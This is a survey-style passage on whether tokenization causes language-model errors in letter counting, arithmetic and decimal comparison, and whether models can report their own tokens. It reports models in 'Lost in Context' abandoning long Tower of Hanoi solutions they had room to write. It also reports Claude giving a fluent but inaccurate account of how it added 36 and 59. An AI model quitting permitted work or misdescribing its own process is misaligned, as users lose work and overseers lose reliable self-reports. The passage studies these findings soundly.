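Other researchers look for patterns in the errors without changing the input. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. They marked a word wrong if any of its letter counts was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17 percent of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

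The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, and their errors clustered on letters that occur more than once. Fu and colleagues measured repetition as the number of letters minus the number of different letters, which is 2 for "strawberry" (ten letters, eight different). For GPT-4o, the correlation between errors and repetition was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for word length and 0.19 for the number of tokens. Word frequency made almost no difference.

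Fu and colleagues then looked only at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. They compared words where both copies are in one token, like the r's in "berry", with words where the copies are in different tokens, like the l's in "unbelievable", which GPT-4o receives as "un", "bel" and "ievable". The error rates were similar. Since the models usually recognise a letter that occurs once, Fu and colleagues argue that the models must recognise both l's in "unbelievable" but fail to add them up. They conclude that the main difficulty is counting, not tokenization.

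However, equal error rates do not establish a common cause. A model might fail on "unbelievable" because it adds badly and on "berry" because it has never learned that this token contains two r's. Fu and colleagues list the missing second r as a possible explanation. They also suggest that models may have a habit of answering with small numbers, because most letters occur either once or not at all in a given word. In their data, the models mostly undercounted letters that occur two or three times.

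A more general problem is that the study gave the models every word in its usual tokens. Comparing these words can show what makes counting harder under normal conditions, but not how well the models would count if they received letters. More mistakes on long words than on short ones, for example, would not show that tokenization is harmless.

The number of tokens in a word is also a poor measure of how much of its spelling the tokenizer hides. Longer words have more tokens, but among words of the same length, more tokens means fewer letters in each. The tokenization explanation therefore doesn't predict that more tokens will mean more errors. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested whether they do in a related task, counting the items in a list, and found the opposite. Every model counted random strings more accurately than ordinary items, by 7 to 24 percentage points,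 although each random string had about four times as many tokens. This may be because random strings are also easier to tell apart.

Uzan and Pinter designed CharBench to separate these factors. It has two counting tasks and two tasks about the position of a letter, and it uses more than 10,000 words, spread evenly over lengths from four to ten letters. They tested seven models and measured how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the word and its tokens. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the best of the seven. A negative number means the model did worse as the property increased.

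| Task | Accuracy | Word length | True answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token containing the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 89.5% | −0.099 | −0.340 | 0.009 | not applicable |
| Count the different letters | 65.5% | −0.301 | −0.099 | −0.108 | not applicable |
| Find a letter's first position | 64.7% | −0.136 | −0.170 | 0.059 | −0.245 |
| Find a letter's last position | 63.1% | −0.180 | −0.126 | 0.020 | −0.259 |

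Accuracy in counting one letter depends mostly on the true count and hardly at all on the number of tokens, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' findings. But when asked for a letter's position, GPT-4o makes more errors if the token containing the letter is longer. This fits Hiraoka and Inui's finding that embeddings carry good information about a token's first letter and much less about the order of the rest.

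The effect of token length is less clear in the weaker models. Averaged over all seven models, the letter's position correlated more strongly with errors in finding its first occurrence (−0.306) than the length of its token did (−0.230). All of these correlations are modest, and none comes from an intervention.

Counting one letter was the easiest task in CharBench by a wide margin. Uzan and Pinter suspect that developers worked on it specifically after the publicity about "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that in November 2025 some chatbots answered the standard strawberry question correctly but failed on slight variations of it. A right answer to the famous question is therefore weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

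### A count that the model holds but does not give

The tendency to give small numbers also appears in the work of Datta and colleagues, who examined the internal activity of small open models as they counted. They gave the models 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer, so the models could not reason first.

The Qwen and Gemma models scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing because they nearly always answered "1". The Llama models scored about the same, but spread their answers almost evenly over "1", "2" and "3".

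Datta and colleagues trained probes at three positions in Qwen2.5-3B to find where the correct count gets lost. In the early layers, probes on single tokens predicted how often a letter occurs in the token with over 90 percent accuracy. Probes at the last token of the word predicted the count for the whole word with over 80 percent accuracy, so the model had combined most of the information from the word's tokens by that point. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy was consistently below 80 percent, which means some of the information does not reach that position.

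The last layers then reduce accuracy further. Datta and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the internal values at earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the final layer shifted about 9 percent of the probability away from the right answer. The final feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately, shifted another 8 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final feed-forward block caused nearly all of the effect. Models with up to nine billion parameters showed the same pattern, and versions trained to follow instructions still got only about 40 percent right.

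The probes could read the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong, but tokenization could still be a more distant cause of the error. A separately trained probe can detect a signal that is too weak for the model to use. If the model had a stronger signal about the letters, the correct count might override its tendency to answer "1". Datta and colleagues used the usual tokens throughout, so their experiments can't show whether this would happen.

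Requiring a model to answer at once contributes to its counting errors. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o came close to 100 percent on all their counting tasks when it reasoned before answering, even though the question was still split into its usual tokens. This result is compatible with the tokenization explanation, because reasoning models often spell the text out first, as Hou and colleagues observed. Reasoning can therefore provide both the individual letters and the steps needed to count them, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two the model lacked when it answered at once.

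Training can also improve counting without any change to the tokenizer. After Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on letter counting with worked solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 70.4 percent. Tokenization therefore does not make letter counting impossible. The improvement did not carry over to counting the distinct letters in a word, where the same model's accuracy fell from 57.8 to 35.0 percent.

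### Models that receive spelling or bytes

Researchers can train a model with access to letters instead of giving unfamiliar tokens to a model that is already trained. This avoids the main weakness of re-tokenization, because the model learns to use the input it will later receive.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes the smaller of two such changes. The tokenizer stays the same, but the embedding of each token t becomes the average of two lists of values:

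e(t) = ½ [e_token(t) + e_spelling(t)]

The first list is the ordinary embedding. The second is a scaled sum of embeddings for the token's first 16 bytes, where each English letter is one byte. Before adding them up, the program rotates the values in each byte's embedding by an amount that depends on the byte's position, so that "tea" and "eat" give different sums.

The researchers trained two 918-million-parameter models on the same text in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and one with the new ones. The model with the new embeddings counted letters correctly 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.6 percent for the ordinary model. It also did better at naming the letter at a given position, with 16.2 percent accuracy compared with 10.3 percent. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the other model answered 3.

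Both models receive the same number of tokens and do practically the same amount of computation, so the improvement must come from the changed embeddings. The new embeddings removed only about a sixth of the counting errors, even though the spelling was in the input, and neither model could reverse a single word. But the models are very small, and a larger one might make better use of the same information.

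The more radical change is to replace tokens with bytes. Training a large byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted existing models instead. It started from Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. It added a small network that reads the text byte by byte and a component that groups the bytes into patches, mostly along the old token boundaries. The original model processes the patches, and a second small network turns the result back into bytes.

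In the first stage of training, the new components learned to imitate the inputs and outputs of the original model, which stayed fixed. In the second, the whole system trained together so that the original part could learn to use information about individual letters. The conversion took less than 1 percent of the training that such a model usually needs. The method appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. LMU Munich's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the converted models do better at spelling a word backwards.

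The preprint reports scores on CUTE and on EXECUTE, a similar benchmark that covers other languages. Bolmo is the converted version of Olmo 3, and the last three models were trained on bytes from the start.

| Model | Input | CUTE | EXECUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | tokens | 56.9 | 55.1 |
| Bolmo 7B | bytes | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| EvaByte 6.5B | bytes | 50.8 | 43.8 |
| TFree-Hat 7B | bytes | 54.2 | 41.6 |
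| BLT 7B | bytes | 52.3 | 46.3 |

Converting Olmo 3 into the byte-based Bolmo halved its errors on the CUTE test, from 43.1 to 21.4 percent. Some of the gain may come from practice, because Minixhofer and colleagues added CUTE-style exercises to the training data, though none from the test itself. However, they also gave the unconverted Olmo 3 the same additional training, and Bolmo still did better, so the change to bytes itself helped.

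Yet the other byte-level models all scored below Olmo 3, which reads tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that skill with letters comes mainly from the amount of training, and that byte-level models acquire it sooner. Olmo 3 probably had much more training than the three models trained on bytes from the start. A model can therefore fail to benefit from receiving every letter, and one that reads tokens can partly make up for not receiving them. Bolmo's results concern spelling and editing, since CUTE has no letter-counting task.

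### When "I read tokens" is the right explanation

Whether a model is right to blame its tokenizer depends on the task and on whether it had room to work out the answer.

| Task | Is tokenization the cause of the errors? |
|---|---|
| Counting letters in a long string with a running count | Yes, for most of them |
| Counting a letter in a word and answering at once | In part, alongside weak counting and a habit of giving small numbers |
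| Finding the position of a letter in a word | Probably, but the evidence is only correlational |
| Inserting, deleting or swapping letters | To a large extent, since conversion to bytes helped beyond the effect of practice |
| Reversing a word | Unclear: converted models improved, but spelling-aware embeddings did not help a small one |

The best-known error, miscounting the r's in "strawberry" when answering without any reasoning, belongs to the second row. A model would be right to say that tokenization makes such mistakes more likely, but it would have less support for saying that tokenization caused the particular mistake it had just made. Zheng and colleagues' experiment confirmed tokenization as the cause of at least 70 of Llama-3.1-8B's 335 miscounts. In most of the other cases, the model still miscounted when it received every letter separately, either because something else was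 wrong or because the unfamiliar input caused a new error.

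## Experiments on arithmetic errors and models' accounts of how they calculate

To add two long numbers, a model needs information about the digits in each token and has to match the tokens of one number with those of the other. Some tokenizers group digits in ways that make this matching hard. Researchers can change the grouping without changing the digits, so sums allow a cleaner test than words do of whether tokenization causes errors. Addition also has a standard school method, so researchers can compare a model's description of how it calculates with how it actually calculates.

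### Digit groups that do not line up

Zheng and colleagues give the example 8492079913 + 4877278482, which equals 13369358395. Llama 3.1's tokenizer, like GPT-4's, groups the digits in threes from the left.

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 / 207 / 991 / 3 | 8 / 492 / 079 / 913 |
| Second number | 487 / 727 / 848 / 2 | 4 / 877 / 278 / 482 |
| Answer | 133 / 693 / 583 / 95 | 13 / 369 / 358 / 395 |

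When digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer comes from the two groups above it, plus at most a carried 1. For example, 079 + 278 is 357, and the 1 carried from 913 + 482 makes it 358.

When digits are grouped from the left, the first groups of the two numbers, 849 and 487, add up to 1336. The first token of the answer holds only three of these digits, so the 6 moves into the second token, 693, where it is followed by the first two digits of 935, the sum of the second pair of groups including its carry. Every later token in the answer also mixes digits from two pairs of groups. This happens because the answer is one digit longer than the inputs. If it also had ten digits, the groups would line up whether they were formed from the left or the right.

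Singh and Strouse tested how digit grouping affects addition in 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using pairs of seven- to nine-digit numbers. Each prompt began with eight solved sums. When commas made the tokenizer group digits from the right, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 percent for GPT-4.

Dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, so the gain did not come from the familiar look of numbers with commas. The additional tokens did not explain it either, because padding the sums with spaces didn't help, and separators that kept the digits grouped from the left often made the results worse.

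The errors also point to misalignment. In a larger set of sums with digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 did well when the answer was as long as one of the inputs, but got only 8.25 percent right when the answer was longer than both. Apart from a few invalid answers, all its wrong answers to the sums in this second group had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 6 that moves into the second token. More carries make a sum harder for people, but the number of carries had no clear effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy.

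When solved examples showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model evidently had enough information about the digits in its tokens to regroup them in writing, but it did not regroup them internally. Spelling out a word before counting its letters helps in a similar way.

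### The same digits in other tokens

Zheng and colleagues did not need commas, because they could give Llama-3.1-8B any tokens they chose. They tested it on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits from the right raised accuracy from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. As a share of the original errors, the improvement is

(63.5 − 29.8) / 63.5 ≈ 0.53

so just over half of the errors went away, compared with about a fifth when the same researchers gave the same model single letters to count.

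The arithmetic figure is also easier to interpret because the two main objections to the letter-counting result largely don't apply. Llama routinely processes three-digit tokens, so the input is familiar, and a ten-digit number takes four tokens in either grouping, so the model gets no extra computation.

The model still got 298 of the 1,000 problems wrong. Some of these errors may also be due to grouping, because the models in this study generally wrote their answers in the usual tokens regardless of how the input was tokenized. If Llama did so here, its answers were still grouped from the left.

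When a model gets a long sum wrong and blames tokenization, that explanation would be well grounded if its tokenizer groups digits from the left, but false if it reads one digit per token, because its digits can't be grouped wrongly.

### Long sums in newer models

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that models that read numbers as single digits still misalign them. They asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two random numbers and write only the answer, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent on longer numbers for every model that could not run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it sometimes failed to do so or copied the result wrongly.

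Most errors were of two types. In a misalignment error, the answer begins as if the model had shifted one of the numbers. The sum 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds to 10. The two types made up 87.9 percent of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

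Misalignment depended on the tokenizer. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes from the left, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, leaving no shorter token at the end. Models also tended to shift numbers by the length of one token. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use single-digit tokens, typically shifted it by one.

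However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment and that mixing token lengths cancels part of this benefit. The models differ in much besides their tokenizers, so the comparison can't confirm either effect. But it shows that single-digit tokens alone don't ensure that a model lines up long numbers correctly.

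Close carry errors looked more like random slips. If a model makes one with probability p at each close carry, and a sum has n of them, the chance that it avoids them all is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 2 percent and there are 15 close carries, a typical number for a 75-digit sum, this chance is about 74 percent. The formula assumes that one slip does not make another more likely. Its predictions matched the position of the first carry error closely for Gemma 3 and roughly for several other models.

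When a model blames its tokens for a wrong sum, it is usually possible to judge that explanation from the single case, because the wrong answer usually shows which of the two types of error the model made. This is rarely possible when a model miscounts letters. "My tokens did not line up" is a plausible explanation if GPT-5 shifted a number, but there is little reason to blame the tokens if it only failed to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

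The best current models add numbers of ordinary length reliably. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Of the 220 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All of these three models' errors were on the 40 sums with 300 or 1,000 digits, so Gemini failed on about a third of those. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete and in the same form as its correct ones, so a user would have seen no sign of an error. These models had room to work through the sums, whereas Bie and colleagues asked theirs for just the answer, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't give an exact measure of progress.

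Mohsenvand's own system solved all 220 problems with a much smaller model, which handled one step at a time from an image of at most three digits. A conventional program moved the model from column to column, so it never had to align the digits. Before its special training, the model got only 12 of the 2,446 possible steps right. Seeing clear, separate digits was not enough without training, although the unfamiliar image format may also have contributed to the errors.

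### Why a model might say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9

Some chatbots have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or than 9.8. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this error to tokenization. Many tokenizers split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". According to the survey, the model compares the last tokens and answers that 9.11 is larger because 11 is larger than 9.

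In rival explanations, the model reads the digits correctly but takes them for something other than decimals. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, Bible verse 9:11 comes after 9:9, and September 11 comes after September 9. All three kinds of text are common on the web. The cause was unclear enough that Steinhardt, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, listed the mistake among several puzzling behaviours to study with Monitor, a tool that describes in words what activates each of a model's neurons.

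If the token "11" causes the mistake, models that read 11 as two separate digits should make it less often. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Llama 3 has a single token for each of 10, 99 and 100, while Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. Comparing error rates across these families would help test this explanation, but giving one model the same number in both forms would be a better test, as in the experiments on letter counting.

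Even when a number is a single token, a model may still represent its digits. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Llama 3 8B had to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit. Its error rate depended little on how close the numbers were, whereas a model that stored their sizes would be expected to make more errors on close numbers. The paper argues that the model instead represents numbers digit by digit. This could itself cause errors with decimals, so it is another alternative to the token explanation.

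Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested the mistake by asking Llama-3.1-8B which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, in different formats. The model always answered correctly when the question ended with a plain "Answer:", and always incorrectly when "Q:" and "A:" marked the question and the answer. It also made the error in at least 95 percent of runs with the official chat format.

The question was the same each time, so the tokens of the two numbers cannot explain the error by themselves. They could still contribute if the error requires both those tokens and a certain format.

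Sandoval then took the attention pattern from one layer during a correct run and inserted it into a run in the question-and-answer format. The model gave the right answer every time, and the reverse swap made it give the wrong one. The paper reports 1,000 runs of each kind, but with randomness in the model's choice of words turned off, so the repeats add little evidence beyond the first run.

The results for other pairs of numbers are more informative about the cause.

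| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | fixed the error |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | no error to fix |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | no error to fix |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | no error to fix |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | did not fix the error |

Sandoval's text says that the intervention worked for 80 percent of the pairs, but these results show that it worked for one of the two pairs that needed it.

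A model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong, since 12 is larger than 7, 85 is larger than 9, and 25 is larger than 4. Llama got three of them right in both formats. This counts against the survey's version of the token explanation, at least for this model, and against the idea that the model always treats such numbers as versions or verses, because version 8.12 also comes after version 8.7.

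Both pairs Llama got wrong contain ".11". An association with September 11 might explain the error for 9.11 but not for 10.11, and Sandoval's swap did not test any such association. Five pairs are too few to choose between the explanations. When a chatbot confidently attributes this mistake to its tokenizer, it is repeating a popular hypothesis, and the simplest version of that hypothesis fits these results poorly.

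### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An experiment on a much easier sum allows a direct comparison between a model's method and its description of that method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. To see what influenced the answer, they built a substitute for parts of the model from units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9.

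Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when Claude was given only the sum, so being asked by a person had not made Claude switch to the school method.

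Claude's description was partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But the researchers found no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. Claude also did not mention the route that approximates the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people describe carrying, whereas it learned to add through training that adjusted its internal values until its answers were right, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

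An intervention on another task confirmed that the last-digit rule affects what the model writes. Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal in an academic citation. The correct year was 1959 plus 36, so the task again required adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

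The evidence that Claude does not carry is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model does, so they could have missed a carrying step. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous, since a person might answer it by showing that the result is correct.

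The model's answer, 95, is correct, so this example does not show a tokenization error. It is still relevant to tokenization because the model's explanation of its calculation was fluent and familiar but did not match what the researchers found inside the model. The explanation "I miscounted because I read tokens" could be inaccurate in the same way.

Language models other than Claude also use several rough methods at once. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites findings that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons rather than one general procedure. It also describes a small Llama model trained on arithmetic. The last digit of each input could be recovered from the model's internal values, but the last digit of the sum was nearly absent from them, and accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits.

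### Steps written before the answer

Claude described its method only after it had answered. When a model writes out the steps before answering, they may become part of the calculation. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared the carries a model writes down with its internal information about carries.

Dalton used three versions of Olmo 3 7B, taken after successive stages of training. In the first of these stages the model imitated example answers, in the second it learned from preferences between answers, and in the third it was rewarded for correct solutions through reinforcement learning. The problems involved adding numbers with two, four or six digits.

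Probes recovered the carries from the model's internal values about equally well in the first and final versions. Dalton then tried to change a carry inside the model, using pairs of problems where the change should alter exactly one digit of the answer. The more successful of two techniques produced the predicted answer in 12.5 percent of cases for the final version and 1.6 percent for the first. The other technique never produced it in 64 attempts. The model's internal values therefore contain information about the carries, but the experiment does not establish that the model uses it to calculate.

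The written steps had a clearer effect. Writing them raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in cases where it completed its answer both with and without them. Dalton also gave each version steps written by another. All three versions did best with steps from the final one, so reinforcement learning had improved the steps more than the ability to use them.

Dalton tested whether the statements about carrying mattered by preventing the model from attending to them. Blocking the sentence that used a carry made no more difference than blocking a random one, perhaps because the sentence before it usually contained the carry as well. Blocking both sentences made the final version change the corresponding digit of its answer more often than blocking a random pair did. Other digits changed too, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so the missing carry may not be the only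 reason the digit changed.

If Olmo writes "carry the 1" before giving an answer, those words can help produce the answer, even if the model would have added the numbers differently without them. Claude described carrying only after it had answered 95, so the description could not have influenced that answer.

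## Tests of whether models can detect and count their own tokens

When a model's tokenizer is public, anyone can check the model's statements about tokens against the tokenizer's output. This is much easier than checking Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, which required researchers to trace the calculation inside the model. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini are not public, but Anthropic and Google each offer a service that returns the number of tokens in a text. Outsiders can therefore check how many tokens these models say a text has, but not where they say it is split.

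### Unusual tokens that look like misspellings

The most direct test of whether a model notices its token boundaries is a side experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They wanted to explain why base models, which have only learned to continue text, respond differently to prompts in single-letter tokens than instruct models, which have also learned to answer requests. Instruct models replied in fluent English, but base models produced garbled text. One base model began its reply to a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". At best, about a third of the words base models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words.

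Zheng and colleagues suspected that both base and instruct models interpret the unusual tokens as misspellings. A base model would then continue in the same style, while an instruct model would treat the misspelled request as someone else's text and answer it normally. To test this, they gave the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B two tasks using 500 common English words.

In one task, models had to repeat a word split into single-letter tokens, correcting any typos. In the other, they were given ten solved examples and then had to choose which of two words was misspelled. One word was spelled correctly but split into single-letter tokens, such as "farmer". The other was in its usual tokens but had one letter added, removed or replaced, such as "farme".

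| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated the word correctly | Identified the real misspelling |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.8% | 48.2% |
| Instruct | 92.0% | 55.8% |

A model that guesses on the second task has a 50 percent chance of being right on each question, so over 500 questions it will usually score between about 46 and 54 percent. The base model scored within this range and the instruct model slightly above it. The instruct model may therefore have some ability to tell the two apart, although Zheng and colleagues describe both results as random.

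A model that used only the text should do well, because "farmer" is spelled correctly and "farme" is not. A model that took more pieces as a sign of worse spelling would nearly always choose "farmer" as the worse spelling and score close to zero. A score near 50 percent is consistent with a model that rates both words as about equally wrong.

Such a mistake would be reasonable. When a common word appears in unfamiliar tokens during training, it is usually because someone misspelled it. Correctly spelled words almost never appear that way, so the model has little chance to learn that they can. If this explanation is right, the unusual split affects the model's judgement, but the model misinterprets it as a spelling error.

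This conclusion would be firmer if Zheng and colleagues had given a score for the same question with both words in their usual tokens. Without that control, Llama-3.1-8B may just find one-letter misspellings hard to spot or handle the two-option format badly. A model that always answered "A" would also score about 50 percent if the order of the options was random.

The model could have scored high on repeating words even if it detected something odd, because the instructions told it to correct typos. It may have treated "farmer" as a misspelling and corrected it. Word-recovery experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating is easy because models largely turn single letters back into words in their early layers.

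The question was also indirect. Llama could report an oddity only as a misspelling, and it wasn't asked how many tokens a word had or where they ended. It might do better if told that the same word can be split into different tokens and asked which of two copies had more.

Finally, the test covered only one model family, and Llama-3.1-8B is unusually sensitive to changes in its tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) compared three models on six tasks in 27 languages. With character-level tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost on average 41 percent of its usual performance, compared with 21 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 16 percent for Qwen3-8B. The other two might well pick out the real misspelling more often, but this could be because the split affects them less. A high score on this test would therefore not show that a model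 is aware of its tokens.

Other evidence shows that token boundaries can influence a model's output even if the model can't report them. Jain, Day and Can found in *Generating output diversity from prompt re-tokenization* that splitting the same prompt into different tokens can lead to different answers. With the changed tokens, models did slightly worse on easy problems but solved some problems that they never solved with the usual tokens, however many times they tried.

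### Estimates of token counts

A model can give a plausible token count without access to its tokens. Roberts and colleagues mention the common rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three quarters of a word. By the character rule, "antidisestablishmentarianism", with 28 letters, would have seven tokens, but Claude's tokenizer splits it into nine. The rule is often more accurate for longer texts, where long and short tokens partly balance out, so a model that learned it from web pages could give reasonable estimates for most documents.

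Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, collected such estimates from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The study was about "context anxiety", an informal term for a model expressing concern that an answer will be too long to write out when it has enough room. It used 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. The models had to write each move on its own line, and the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

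After each attempt, the researchers gave the solution back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. The model could reason before it answered. It did not have to remember its own writing, because the text to be counted was in its input. Igbinedion and colleagues then calculated

T = (the model's estimate) / (the actual number of tokens)

so that a value of 1 means a correct count. When a model had expressed worry about length while solving the puzzle, its estimates were about 24 percent too high on average. When it had not, they were about 19 percent too low.

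Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up on long puzzles because they overestimate the tokens needed. The models made these estimates after their attempts, so the estimates can't have caused them to give up, although the same misjudgement might have caused both. Models also expressed more worry about the harder puzzles, which have longer solutions, so the difference between the two averages may depend partly on solution length.

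The tokens in a Tower of Hanoi solution should be unusually easy to count, because a model would only have to multiply the number of tokens in one line by the number of moves. A line such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C" takes about 13 tokens with most of these tokenizers and about 25 with Claude's. Seven disks need 127 moves, or roughly 1,650 tokens for most of the models and 3,200 for Claude.

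For the same line, the rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token converts nine words to 12 tokens, close to the 13 that most of the models use but less than half of Claude's 25. An average error of about a fifth is therefore no evidence that the models have access to their tokens. Separate results for each model would be more informative, because the Claude models would have to know something about their own tokenizer beyond the general rule to estimate close to 25 tokens per line. The published averages combine all the models and can also hide much larger errors in both directions.

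### Whether models hold a count that they do not report

*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, a post by GradientDissenter on the forum LessWrong, reports informally that no model correctly counted the tokens in a sentence, or wrote a sentence with a requested number of tokens, except occasionally by chance. The answers were plausible but not exact. The post doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts.

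GradientDissenter nevertheless thinks a model probably "knows" how many tokens there are. The number of tokens is a prominent property of the input, and knowing which tokens exist helps a model because they determine what it can write. Developers can also train models to count tokens roughly and stay within short token limits.

If so, the wrong answers come from the way models learn to talk about themselves. Models train on text by people and other models, and they learn to reproduce its answers to questions about someone's inner state, whether or not those answers fit their own state. GradientDissenter worries that a model could be able to introspect and still learn never to do so when asked.

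This explains how a model could represent a token count without reporting it, but the reasons to think it does are weak. A model can represent which tokens exist without representing how many are in a sentence. A model that learns to count roughly after special training may not have represented the count beforehand.

A reader replied to the post that nothing in ordinary training seems to reward an exact count. Training a model to keep to a token budget would reward counting a little, but an estimate to the nearest few hundred tokens would be nearly as good. The reader compared this to human vision, where people have a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye and blood vessels in front of the retina, but can't notice either by introspection. Tokens could similarly be present in everything a model processes without the model being able to notice them.

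The line-breaking experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku support part of each view. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model tracks the number of characters in the current line, starting from a rough measure of how many tokens have passed since the last line break. So at least one model computes something close to a token count without being asked to. But it needs this rough count to predict where lines end, which fits the reader's point that models track what training rewards. Predicting ordinary text hardly ever depends on whether a sentence has 17 tokens or 18, so the reader's reply is more convincing about exact counts, while GradientDissenter may be right that models hold a rough one.

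### An experiment that could decide between them

The reader proposed looking for token counts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal values into features that ideally each stand for one thing. The reader expected to find token-count features in some early layers but hardly any in the parts of the model that handle questions about introspection, and thought either result would be fairly strong evidence.

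On ordinary text, however, this search would have trouble telling a token count from a measure of length, since longer texts nearly always have more tokens. Researchers can separate the two in an open model by changing the tokens while keeping the text the same, as Zheng and colleagues did. Suppose a model's tokenizer normally splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". If the researchers ask how many tokens the word has, the answers should depend on where the model gets its information:

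| Source of the answer | Usual split (3 tokens) | Split into 5 tokens | Single letters (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb based on length | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Memory of how the tokenizer splits the word | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access to the tokens received | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The split into five matters because a model might answer 10 for the single letters by counting letters rather than tokens. If the answers changed with the tokens, as in the last row, that would settle the dispute, because the model would both have the token count and report it.

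If the answers stayed the same, researchers would have to look inside the model. They could train a probe to predict the token count from the model's activations on some texts and test it on others, splitting each text into tokens in several ways. If the probe recovered exact counts just before the model answered, that would favour GradientDissenter. If it recovered only rough counts, or exact counts only in the early layers, that would favour the reader.

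A probe can find information that the model does not use, so researchers would also have to show that the model uses the count. For example, they could alter the values that the probe reads and check whether the model then stops too early or too late when given a token limit.

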